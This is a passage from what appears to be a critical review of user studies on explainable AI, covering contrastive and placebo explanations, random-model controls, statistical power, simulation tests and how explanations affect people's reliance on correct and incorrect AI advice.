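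To generate such an explanation, the system needs to predict what a person is likely to choose. Buçinca and colleagues gave each exercise $y$ a score for a character $x$,

$$f(x,y) = w^\top g(x,y),$$

where $g$ measures how well the exercise fits the character's fitness, goals and preferences, and $w$ holds the weights of those considerations. They estimated one set of weights from an expert's choices and another from the choices of online workers. The expert weights $w_e$ produced the AI's correct answers, and the workers' weights predicted the most tempting alternative. The system then calculated

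$$w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{AI}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{alternative}}),$$

where $\circ$ means that each consideration keeps its own entry. Positive entries show where the AI's choice is better and negative ones where the alternative is better. A language model turned these differences into prose and added facts the reader might need, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

On the final five cases, people who had seen these contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had worked without AI. The advantage over ordinary explanations was moderate (0.35 standard deviations, p = 0.02), or about 0.4 more correct answers out of five. People who had seen ordinary explanations did not learn significantly more than those who had worked without AI.

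Two variants help show why the contrast worked. When the system compared the AI's choice with a random alternative, people scored 41%. This suggests that anticipating their actual mistake matters, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.09). When participants chose first and the system then criticised their answer, they scored 43%. The criticism addressed exactly what each person thought, but people disliked it and felt less competent. Across the AI groups, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned, which is another reason to be cautious about perceived expertise.

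The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable than the comparison between explanations. Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%, but only if they had AI help. People without help averaged about 31%, so some of them probably scored below 20% and stayed in the sample. This would make every kind of AI help look better than it was.

Contrastive explanations also didn't make people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. They did so 58% of the time, the same rate as people given ordinary explanations. Accuracy on those cases was 14% across the AI groups, compared with 29% for people without AI. The design may partly explain this, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative on the screen was wrong too, and usually even less tempting. The final test came right after the training, and participants didn't use the AI again afterwards, so we don't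 know whether the learning lasts or whether it would have helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

### Who gains and who is misled

Lay people seem to be the most likely to be misled by wrong advice. In the stroke experiment they over-relied on the AI more than therapists did, and when the classifier of skin photographs was wrong, written explanations lowered their accuracy more than a prediction alone did. The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from only seven therapists, because the physicians' accuracy in the dermatology experiment was already too low to fall much. Expertise probably gives some protection, though, because someone who can see the right answer has less need to rely on the AI.

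Lay people may accept a wrong diagnosis because the reasons sound good, but experts can make a different mistake. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, the doctors and students who knew what to look for trusted a model because its explanation matched what they knew, even when the explanation described the model poorly. Their knowledge helped them judge whether a highlighted part of the image made medical sense, but not whether the model had used it.

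The benefits of explanations don't appear to rise or fall steadily with expertise. In Wang and Yin's experiments, people gained more on the task they felt they knew better, but in Palod and colleagues' experiment, they gained nothing on the problems they knew best. Explanations may help most when people know enough to check them but not enough to do without them, which would reconcile these results. The non-radiologists who benefited from annotated X-rays fit this description, as do the people who thought they might solve a problem with more time. The latter gained more than either of the other groups from three of the four kinds of explanation.

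The idea is plausible, but it relies on combining results from different tasks, and "expert" means something different in each. Primary care physicians counted as experts in the dermatology experiment, but physicians with broadly similar training counted as non-experts on chest X-rays. How much knowledge counts as the middle probably also depends on the explanation. Readers need their own knowledge to use a bar chart about spruce habitat, while a worked solution or a comparison of two exercises supplies some of it. This could be why even people who could not solve a problem seemed to benefit.

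A direct test would teach randomly chosen people different amounts about one task, then give some the AI's predictions with explanations and others the predictions alone. It would include enough wrong predictions to measure over-reliance. None of these experiments did all three, although the butterfly lesson suggests that teaching a simple task would take only a few minutes.

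## What the explanation is compared with: no explanation, random explanations and random models

Comparing explained predictions with unexplained ones, as Wang and Yin did, can't show whether people use the information in an explanation or simply trust an AI more when it seems to give reasons. Researchers need other control groups to distinguish these effects. The choice of control group also changes the measured benefit of an explanation, sometimes by ten percentage points or more.

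### One result, several different gains

In an invented example, loan clerks are right in 60% of cases on their own, 70% when they see a model's predictions, and 72% when they also see feature contributions. Another group sees the predictions with bars of random length and is also right in 72% of cases. The model alone is right in 75%.

| Comparison group | Accuracy | Apparent gain with explained predictions | Question it answers |
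|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60% | +12 points | Do people decide better with the whole system than without it? |
| AI alone | 75% | −3 points | Would decisions be more accurate without the person? |
| Prediction without explanation | 70% | +2 points | What does adding an explanation change? |
| Prediction with random explanation | 72% | 0 points | Does the information in the explanation matter? |

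Of the 12-point gain, 10 points come from the predictions, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone. The experiment with lung-cancer specialists had the same problem. Some of the 10 points may come from the belief that an AI is helping rather than from the content of the predictions. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reports that people who believed an AI was helping them performed better and faster, although the AI was fake and the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly.

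The clerks compare poorly with the AI alone, so the explanations haven't helped them do better than the model. The bank may still have reason to keep the clerks, since the law may require a human decision and they may know things about borrowers that the model doesn't.

The no-explanation control isolates the effect of adding the bars, which is 2 points. The random-explanation control casts doubt on whether this gain comes from what the bars show about borrowers, because random bars contain no information about them. Bars of any kind may make the model look more credible. Suppose that clerks follow the model in two-thirds of cases, chosen haphazardly, and otherwise use their own judgement. They will be right 70% of the time. If bars lead them to follow it in four-fifths of cases, they will be right 72% of the time. Alternatively, the bars may make clerks slow down and reread the application.

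An experiment whose only control is random explanations can mislead in the other direction. If the random bars had confused the clerks and lowered their accuracy to 66%, they would have been 6 points more accurate with the real bars than with the random ones, but still only 2 points more accurate than with no explanation.

A random-model control tests persuasion more directly. In a second hypothetical experiment, the model's predictions are coin flips, presented in the usual way. Clerks agree with the model 55% of the time when they see only its predictions and 65% of the time when they also see explanations. Clerks who ignored the model would agree with it half the time by chance, so 55% agreement means that they defer to it in about 10% of cases, and 65% means about 30%. The explanations therefore triple how often clerks defer to random predictions.

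The extra deference would barely change the clerks' accuracy. If they are right 60% of the time when they use their own judgement, their accuracy falls only from 59% to 57%, because half of the bad advice happens to be right. Researchers who use a random-model control therefore need to measure agreement as well as accuracy.

The 10-point rise shows that explanations can persuade people who have no good reason to agree with the model, but not that persuasion is their only effect when the model predicts well. The explanations might describe the worthless model accurately, for example by showing that it gives great weight to the last digit of a phone number. A clerk who understood that explanation should agree with the model less.

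### Random highlights on hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) used random explanations as a control in an experiment where people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers wrote the fake ones. The model was simple and gave each word a weight. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews.

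Some participants saw a heat map that coloured the ten words with the largest weights, using darker shades for larger weights. It didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", so it showed something closer to feature importance than to feature contributions.

| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Prediction | 61.9% |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
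| Prediction and heat map | 72.5% |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

People with heat maps did 21 points better than people working alone, 11 points better than people who saw only the prediction, and 14 points worse than the model. All three comparisons are correct, but reporting only one could make the experiment look like a success or a failure.

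The random-explanation control coloured the same number of words, picked at random. People agreed with the model 73.4% of the time with random heat maps and 78.7% with real ones (p < 0.001). Random heat maps also raised agreement significantly compared with the prediction alone. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) re-analysed the experiment and estimated that real heat maps raised accuracy by 10 points and random ones by 7, which suggests that much of the benefit didn't depend on which words were coloured.

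Lai and Tan think the remaining difference in agreement suggests that people can get valuable information from the real heat maps. This would be more convincing if the real heat maps had increased agreement more when the model was right than when it was wrong. The accuracy and agreement figures imply that people with real heat maps followed about 79% of the model's right predictions and about 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found a significant difference between the two rates among people who saw random heat maps (p = 0.015), but not among those who saw real ones. The real heat maps may have been more persuasive simply because they coloured more sensible words. Random heat maps may colour words like "the" or "with", which few people would consider evidence of lying.

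In this experiment, people followed the model more when Lai and Tan told them it was about 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, than when they saw no accuracy figure. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the model was correct "5 out of 10 times". People seem to have treated the percentage as a sign of authority unless its meaning was obvious.

### Faulty explanations for guessing ages

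People are much better at judging ages than at spotting fake reviews. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 people on Mechanical Turk to guess ages from photographs of faces. Most groups saw predictions from the same accurate model, and three of these groups also saw heat maps, which differed in quality. The real maps showed which pixels had influenced the prediction, such as those around the eyes. The "spurious" maps came from a different model that had learned to use background brightness, so they often highlighted the wall behind the person. The random maps highlighted arbitrary patches near the edge of the photograph.

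| What people saw with the photograph | Average error in years (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 (9.4–10.5) |
| Prediction | 8.4 (7.8–9.0) |
| Prediction and real map | 8.0 (7.5–8.5) |
| Prediction and spurious map | 8.5 (8.0–9.1) |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 (8.1–9.2) |
| (Model alone) | 8.5 (8.3–8.7) |

The predictions clearly helped. The errors with maps were in the order one would expect if explanation quality matters, but none of the differences among the four groups with predictions was statistically significant. Faulty maps also didn't significantly reduce how closely people followed the model, even when its prediction was poor.

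Another group saw no maps, but the instructions introduced the AI as "Pat", a teammate who isn't perfect, and a cartoon of Pat appeared beside each prediction. This group's average error was 8.0 years, the same as with real maps. The name and cartoon give no information about anyone's age, so this group is a useful control for testing whether explanations work by making people more comfortable with the AI.

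Some participants noticed that the faulty maps were strange. One person in the random group wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features but the ages sound mostly correct", and so more or less went with its guesses. Asked how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, participants rated the real maps 5.4 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.1 and the random ones 4.7. They don't seem to have studied the maps for long, since they spent 5.9 seconds on each photograph with real maps and 5.2 seconds with predictions alone.

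Random displays increased agreement with the model on hotel reviews but not measurably on ages. This could be because anyone can look at a face and judge whether "34" is plausible without the map, whereas a reader who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little to go on except how convincing the AI looks. If so, explanations would be most persuasive, whatever their content, to people who know least about the task. But two experiments with different displays and measures are not enough to establish this.

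### When guessing isn't 50%

Even when a question has only two possible answers, a study can still need a control group that sees random explanations, because people with no information may not be right half the time. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) show why in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*.

The 796 participants saw bar charts for two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. The researchers had trained one model on listings from New York and the other on listings from Los Angeles, so the New York model was always the right choice. The charts showed SHAP values, the weights of ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of simple linear model) or, for a "placebo" group, random importances. Half of the participants saw charts based on 19 features, and the other half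 saw charts based on those and eight more.

| Explanation | Right choices, 19 features | Right choices, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With the larger set, people who saw random charts were right 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suggest that they may have picked the model shown with the lower error, although they were told not to rely on this. That strategy would have been right in six of ten examples with the larger set and five of ten with the smaller one, which closely matches the results.

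SHAP improved choices on the larger set by 19.5 points compared with a coin toss and by 9.3 points compared with the placebo. On the smaller set, its advantage over the placebo was only 3.1 points, which could easily be due to chance with about 100 people per group. Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than the placebo on the larger set, perhaps because its charts led people away from the simple clue on the screen.

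The experiment by Dinu and colleagues can't show whether people would have chosen better with no explanation, because every group saw an explanation of some kind. The paper nevertheless presents its results as a challenge to the idea that any explanation is better than none. The experiment also tested whether people could choose between models, which is a different task from deciding whether to believe one prediction.

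### Noticing that a model is defective

A model trained on random labels works well as a random-model control because it learns nothing useful but produces predictions and explanations in the same format as other models. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included one in a study of whether people notice model defects. The 54 participants played quality testers at a company selling dog-breed recognition software. For each model, they saw photographs with the model's breed predictions and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether it was ready for customers.

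Participants firmly rejected the model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of heat map, but they said this was mainly because it named the wrong breeds. They rejected a model with some of its weights reset for the same reason. This experiment shows that people can recognise a useless model when they can see that its answers are wrong, but it doesn't show that explanations help them do it.

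A model that had learned to recognise backgrounds was a better test of the explanations. Its training photographs always showed Chihuahuas against a blue sky, for example, and beagles in a canyon. Such a model can name every breed correctly as long as the backgrounds stay the same, so its answers don't reveal the defect. The table shows participants' average ratings of this model and a normal one, for three common ways of calculating heat maps from a neural network.

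| Type of heat map | Normal model | Model that used backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from heat maps, but the results in the table look more mixed. With Gradient and SmoothGrad, ratings fell by more than 1.5 points, and most participants said that the maps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. With Integrated Gradients, people rated the defective model at least as highly as the normal one. The photographs may also have revealed the defect, since the researchers had pasted dogs onto a small number of artificial backgrounds. The study had no group without heat maps, so we can't tell how much of the fall in ratings came from the photographs.

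More than 80% of the participants had experience with machine learning, so they were probably better than most people at interpreting a heat map that highlights the sky. They also received a guide to the breeds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know nothing about. A loan clerk would have a harder task than these participants, because she can't tell from an application that a prediction of default is wrong.

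### Newer experiments with placebo explanations

Two papers compared explanations that people could act on with "placebic" ones, which resemble explanations but give no useful information. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with help from an AI agent and scored higher with actionable explanations than with placebic ones. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) also found that people with actionable explanations were more accurate and earned larger bonuses. Neither experiment found that people were more satisfied with the actionable explanations.

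These results are more encouraging than those for heat maps because they show that an explanation's content can improve performance. But a company that only asks users whether they like the explanations might miss this benefit, because users may like empty ones just as much.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert readers. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, with or without a written explanation based on SHAP values. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the confidence that the models reported. A comparison with a placebo text showed that this increase depended more on the presence of text than on its content. The result is a useful hypothesis about people but not evidence about them, because a language model may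 respond to extra text for reasons that don't apply to a human reader.

### What the extra controls cost

Each additional control needs its own participants. An experiment that tests four explanation methods against one no-explanation control needs five groups. Adding a random version of each method would bring the total to nine. The methods can't all share one random version, because a chart of random bars isn't a fair placebo for a list of similar cases. Recruiting enough people for nine groups is expensive even with crowd workers, and may be impossible with professionals such as fraud analysts.

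Researchers could recruit fewer participants by showing each person real explanations for some cases and random ones for others. However, someone who notices one absurd explanation may distrust all the later ones, including the real ones, so real and random explanations usually have to be shown to separate groups.

Random controls also involve deceiving people. Chu and colleagues gave all participants who saw maps a guide to interpreting them and asked them to consider the maps when guessing, even if the maps were meaningless. This does little harm when the task is to guess a stranger's age, especially if the researchers explain the deception afterwards. It would be unacceptable to give doctors random advice about real patients, so experiments with a random-model control have to use past or invented cases, where mistakes have no consequences. Telling participants beforehand that the AI may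 be useless would be more honest but wouldn't necessarily remove the placebo effect, since people performed better with a fake AI even after hearing that it was poor.

A random explanation may also look so odd that it stops being a placebo. If a clerk sees a bar showing that missed payments reduced the risk of default, she may conclude that the model is broken and ignore it. The real explanation will then look better than the random one even if it taught people nothing. This may account for some of the gap between real and random heat maps on hotel reviews.

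How odd a random explanation looks depends on domain knowledge. Most people would notice something wrong if previous arrests appeared to lower the risk of reoffending, but far fewer would notice if a random bar showed that a steep slope made spruce more likely. So if Wang and Yin had added random explanations to both of their tasks, these would have looked convincing in the forest task but suspicious in the recidivism task. The gap between real and random explanations would probably have been larger for recidivism, even if people had learned equally little from the real explanations in both tasks.

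One way around this is to show each clerk a real explanation taken from another case. The bars then have typical lengths and mostly sensible directions, so they attract less attention. They still show which features matter to the model in general, but they contain no information about the borrower on the screen. Comparing them with the correct bars would therefore isolate the effect of information specific to that borrower.

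### How many people a null result needs

The chance that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. To detect a difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent decisions. The squared difference in the denominator means that halving the effect roughly quadruples the number required.

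In the invented loan experiment, comparing clerks who see explained predictions (72%) with clerks working alone (60%) takes about 240 decisions per group, while comparing them with clerks who see unexplained predictions (70%) takes about 8,070. Decisions by the same clerk are not fully independent, because some clerks are better than others. If each clerk makes 20 decisions and the correlation between any two of them is 0.02, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.02 = 1.38$. The experiment then needs about 17 clerks per group for the 12-point difference and about 560 for the 2-point difference.

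With 80 clerks per group, the size of Lai and Tan's groups, the experiment would detect the 2-point benefit only about 18% of the time. The rest of the time, researchers would find no significant benefit even though the explanation helps. The comparison with people working alone is therefore the easiest for small experiments to make, even though it is the weaker one.

Comparing real and random explanations is even harder when the expected difference is zero. Suppose both groups of 80 clerks are right 72% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3.7 to +3.7 points, so the real explanations could still be 3 points better than random ones. The researchers would need about 600 clerks per group to show that the two differ by less than 2 points.

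Chu and colleagues planned their sample size more carefully than most. They calculated that 546 guesses per group were enough to detect a difference of one year, then collected about 830, which should have raised the power to 93%. But the intervals in their results suggest that errors varied more than they had assumed, with a standard deviation of about 8 years rather than 6. That would lower the power to roughly 70%, though their statistical model may recover some of it by adjusting for differences between photographs.

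People with real maps were on average 0.4 years more accurate than people with predictions alone. This is a quarter of the benefit of the predictions themselves, so it would be useful if it weren't due to chance. Detecting a difference of this size reliably would take about 6,300 guesses per group. The experiment is good evidence that these maps don't improve guesses by two years, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

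Lukassen and colleagues decided in advance that a change in accuracy of less than about 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They call an effect practically zero only if there is a 95% probability that it falls within that range. Their first task compared the fullest display, which included a written explanation, with the prediction alone. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the probability that it was practically zero was only 35%.

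## Tests of whether people can predict the model

If a clerk understands the loan model, she should be able to say what it will predict. In a forward simulation test, she studies some past borrowers along with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicts the model's output for new borrowers. A new borrower might be someone who missed 2 payments and earns 35 thousand. The model gives this borrower a score of −0.35, so the right answer is "repay", even if the borrower later defaulted.

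In a variant called counterfactual simulation, the clerk sees a borrower and the model's prediction, then says what the model would predict if the borrower were slightly different. Suppose the original applicant, with 3 missed payments and an income of 30 thousand, earned 38 thousand instead. If the clerk has read that an income of 41 thousand would have changed the prediction, she can infer that 38 thousand would not. If she has instead read the counterfactual about missed payments, she has to guess. With feature contributions, she can work out the answer only if she knows the average income and does some arithmetic. Earning 10 thousand less than average added 0.5 to the score, so earning 8 thousand more would remove 0.4 and leave the score just above zero.

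Comprehension tests are simpler. They ask factual questions, such as which feature matters most or what a number on the screen means.

Researchers like these tests because they are easy to score. Running the model gives the right answer, whereas finding out whether a defendant reoffends might take two years. Almost anyone can take part, because the tests require little domain knowledge. Participants also can't score well by copying the model, because its prediction is hidden until they answer.

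However, a clerk can know the model well and still decide badly. Suppose the model is right about 70 borrowers in 100. A clerk who can predict all its outputs but knows nothing else about borrowers can do no better than follow it and be right 70 times. Another clerk can't predict the model at all, but she knows that seasonal workers catch up on their payments in spring. If this lets her correct five of the model's mistakes and she follows it otherwise, she is right 75 times.

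### An early comparison of five methods

Researchers can easily design a simulation test that people can pass without understanding the model. If the screen shows feature contributions for the case in question, people can add them up to get the model's prediction. They can also ignore the model and answer the underlying question themselves. For example, if a clerk is right about 70% of borrowers, the model is right about 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated, her opinion will match the model's prediction 64% of the time.

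Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to avoid both problems. In the forward test, people studied explanations for one set of cases and then predicted the model's outputs for another. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so knowing the true answers did not help.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some worked with a model that classified the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, and others with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for altered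 versions of cases, first without explanations of the original cases and then with them.

The methods included LIME and anchors. The "decision boundary" method showed a series of small edits leading to a counterfactual, and the prototype method showed a typical training example that resembled the case. The composite method combined all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once people had explanations. The first two columns group the answers by subject, and the last two group the same answers by type of test. An asterisk marks results with p < 0.05.

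| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Two of the 20 results are significant, and about one would be significant by chance if no method worked. The 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of each figure, so most of these methods could have a useful effect or no effect. No group went through the material twice without explanations, so some of the gains may come from seeing the same cases a second time.

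An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict the model, as happened with one film review. The model rated a sentence as positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet", meaning that the model nearly always rates similar sentences containing that word as positive. In the altered sentence, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and there were other changes, and the model rated it as negative. The anchor applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave people no way to predict this. People who had seen explanations of various kinds gave 13 answers about the altered sentence, and 7 were right.

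Participants also could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A clerk with the explanation in front of her doesn't have this problem, so a forward test may underestimate how much the explanation helps her with the case at hand.

Hase and Bansal also asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The ratings didn't detectably predict who would answer the counterfactual questions correctly. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. People gave the composite some of the highest ratings, although it produced no clear improvement. They also liked LIME, which did help on the income data.

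### Counterfactuals, causes and ranges

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, report a larger experiment on a subject that most adults know something about. They asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify drinkers as over the legal driving limit. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, sex, how long the person had been drinking, and whether their stomach was full or empty.

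Participants first judged whether each of 40 drinkers was over the limit, and learned the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 more drinkers with no feedback or explanations.

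Over both rounds, people who read counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for those who read causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but by fewer than two right answers in 40. The causal group didn't differ significantly from either.

People reported more satisfaction with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and more trust (26.2 against 20.2 on a summed trust scale). Warren and colleagues describe this as a dissociation between what people liked and how well they did. This is partly because the difference in accuracy was measured imprecisely. The 2.2-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly −1.5 to +5.9, so counterfactuals may well teach people a little more than causal explanations do. People given causal explanations trusted the app slightly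 less than the control group, who got no explanation (23.1), though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly higher than the control group's. They may have trusted the app less because they were annoyed by reading 40 explanations that each named one cause without saying how much it mattered.

Whichever explanation they had read, people also improved between the two rounds on questions about sex and stomach fullness, but not on those about units, weight or duration. Sex and stomach fullness each had two possible values, which are easier to learn about than 60. A clerk might likewise learn more from counterfactuals about home ownership than from those about income.

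Counterfactuals usually give one exact value, which may make it hard to see the general pattern. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether ranges work better. A point counterfactual might state that a model would value a house at €50,000 less if it had 90 square metres of living space instead of 110. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 85 to 95. Their 236 online participants saw one of these, SHAP feature importance scores, or no explanation, and went through three rounds:

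- In the first, they saw 20 houses with the AI's valuation and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
- In the second, they saw 20 more houses without the valuation or explanation, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would say. They saw the AI's answer and the explanation afterwards.
- In the third, they chose for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves.

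People shown intervals estimated prices better than the control group in the first round, by about 0.16 standard deviations (p < 0.05). They also chose the AI more often in the third round, but only for houses whose features were all visible. People shown point counterfactuals or feature importance did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure.

The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. In the first round, point counterfactuals had an estimated benefit of 0.12 standard deviations (p = 0.079), compared with 0.16 for intervals. Intervals probably help a little, and point counterfactuals may help almost as much.

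They also count the first round as a measure of how well people understood the model. But participants saw the AI's valuation while estimating the true price, so that round tested assisted decisions. The forward simulation test came in the second round, where the four groups did about equally well. The people who saw intervals therefore made somewhat better price estimates but were not measurably better at predicting the AI.

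### Explanations that point to the wrong place

All these tests assume that the explanation describes the model fairly accurately, which users usually can't check. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the explanation is inaccurate. They drew wiggly curves at random and added a bump or a dip to a short stretch of each one. A simulated AI labelled curves with an added bump "A" and curves with an added dip "B". People could hardly find the altered stretch without help, because the rest of the curve had bumps and dips of similar size.

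The explanation was a heat map that, in the correct version, covered the part of the curve that decided the label. In the other versions, Baer and colleagues shifted the map sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it still overlapped that part. Even the correct map didn't reveal the label, because people had to look at the curve underneath and work out that a bump meant A. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the label of 20 more. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

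| Overlap with the deciding stretch | Right predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than with correct maps (100%). The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues see signs of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, since accuracy barely fell below 70% overlap. But accuracy was already down to 54.4% by then, and guessing would score 50%, so it had little room to fall further. A steady decline that levelled off near 50% would look much the same.

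With correct maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the curves right, while many of the others were close to guessing. With maps that had only 70% or 55% overlap, no one scored above 75%. The poor maps seem to have prevented people from discovering the rule, which fewer than half appear to have discovered even with correct maps.

Every participant saw a map, so the experiment can't show whether the worst maps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place. It is also unclear where real explanations would fall on this scale, because different measures of correctness give different answers.

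Of the 23 people who predicted well with correct maps, only 12 named the right pattern, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned the pattern but been unable to describe it, since abstract curves are hard to put into words. Others may have learned a trick for reading the map without understanding the AI's rule. The reverse was common in the 85% group, where nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern scored below 80%. Researchers would therefore classify many participants differently depending on which of the two measures they used.

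People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to either. With correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although the group's predictions were barely better than chance.

### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Someone can answer questions about what an explanation shows and still draw false conclusions from it. For example, a clerk might correctly read that missed payments rank first, but then assume that any rejected borrower would be accepted with one fewer missed payment. This is false for borrowers who are far from the borderline.

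In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people form false beliefs from accurate explanations. They asked 200 people to judge two statements about an explanation, one about something it showed and one about something it left out. The explanations described simple models and were all accurate, so any false belief came from the reader.

People understood feature importance and pictures of the model's decision boundary better than counterfactuals or a display of the model's structure, but they also drew more unsupported conclusions from the first two. Those who recognised that an explanation left something out were less confident than those who wrongly thought they could work it out from the explanation. A comprehension test that asked only about the contents of the display would have ranked feature importance near the top without measuring the false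 beliefs that came with it.

In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, people relied more on correct advice when they saw counterfactuals, but rated them as harder to understand than feature-based explanations. People who saw counterfactuals also said they understood the information about the AI less well than people who saw no explanation. These lower ratings may partly reflect a sensible awareness that one altered case doesn't show how the whole model works. They could equally reflect confusion, since the ratings measure only how well people thought they understood.

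### Predicting the AI and deciding with it

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two kinds of test, using the same AI and explanations in both. The task was to judge from a photograph whether fat made up more than a given percentage of a meal's nutrients. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer for about three-quarters of the meals. Its answers came with either four photographs of meals that it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Either explanation could reveal a mistake. For example, the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

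In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide about 24 meals. They saw the true fat content and the explanation, but not the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people decided about the meals themselves. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation and an explanation. In both experiments, everyone who saw explanations had photographs for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

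| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Right predictions, all meals | 64% | 64% |
| Right predictions, faulty explanations | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Right decisions, AI right | 78% | 81% |
| Right decisions, AI wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

When people predicted the AI's output, explanations that showed similar meals and explanations that listed ingredients were equally useful, but people trusted the AI more with similar meals, and 62% preferred them. When people made their own decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 68% found them more helpful, yet people caught considerably more of the AI's mistakes with similar meals (p = 0.01).

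If a company chose between the two designs by how accurately people predicted the AI, it would see no difference and might pick the cheaper one. If it asked people who had used the system for real decisions which design they liked, it would pick the ingredient lists, with which people missed more errors. If it asked the people who had only predicted the AI, it would pick the design that was better for catching errors. That looks like a coincidence, since those people predicted the AI no more accurately with the design they preferred.

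Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations in either experiment, so the decision test added to the prediction test's findings only in cases where the AI was wrong. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong in each half, each participant saw only about three mistakes with each kind of explanation. But each participant saw both kinds, which makes the comparison more precise, and Buçinca and colleagues report repeating both experiments with almost the same design and getting the same main results.

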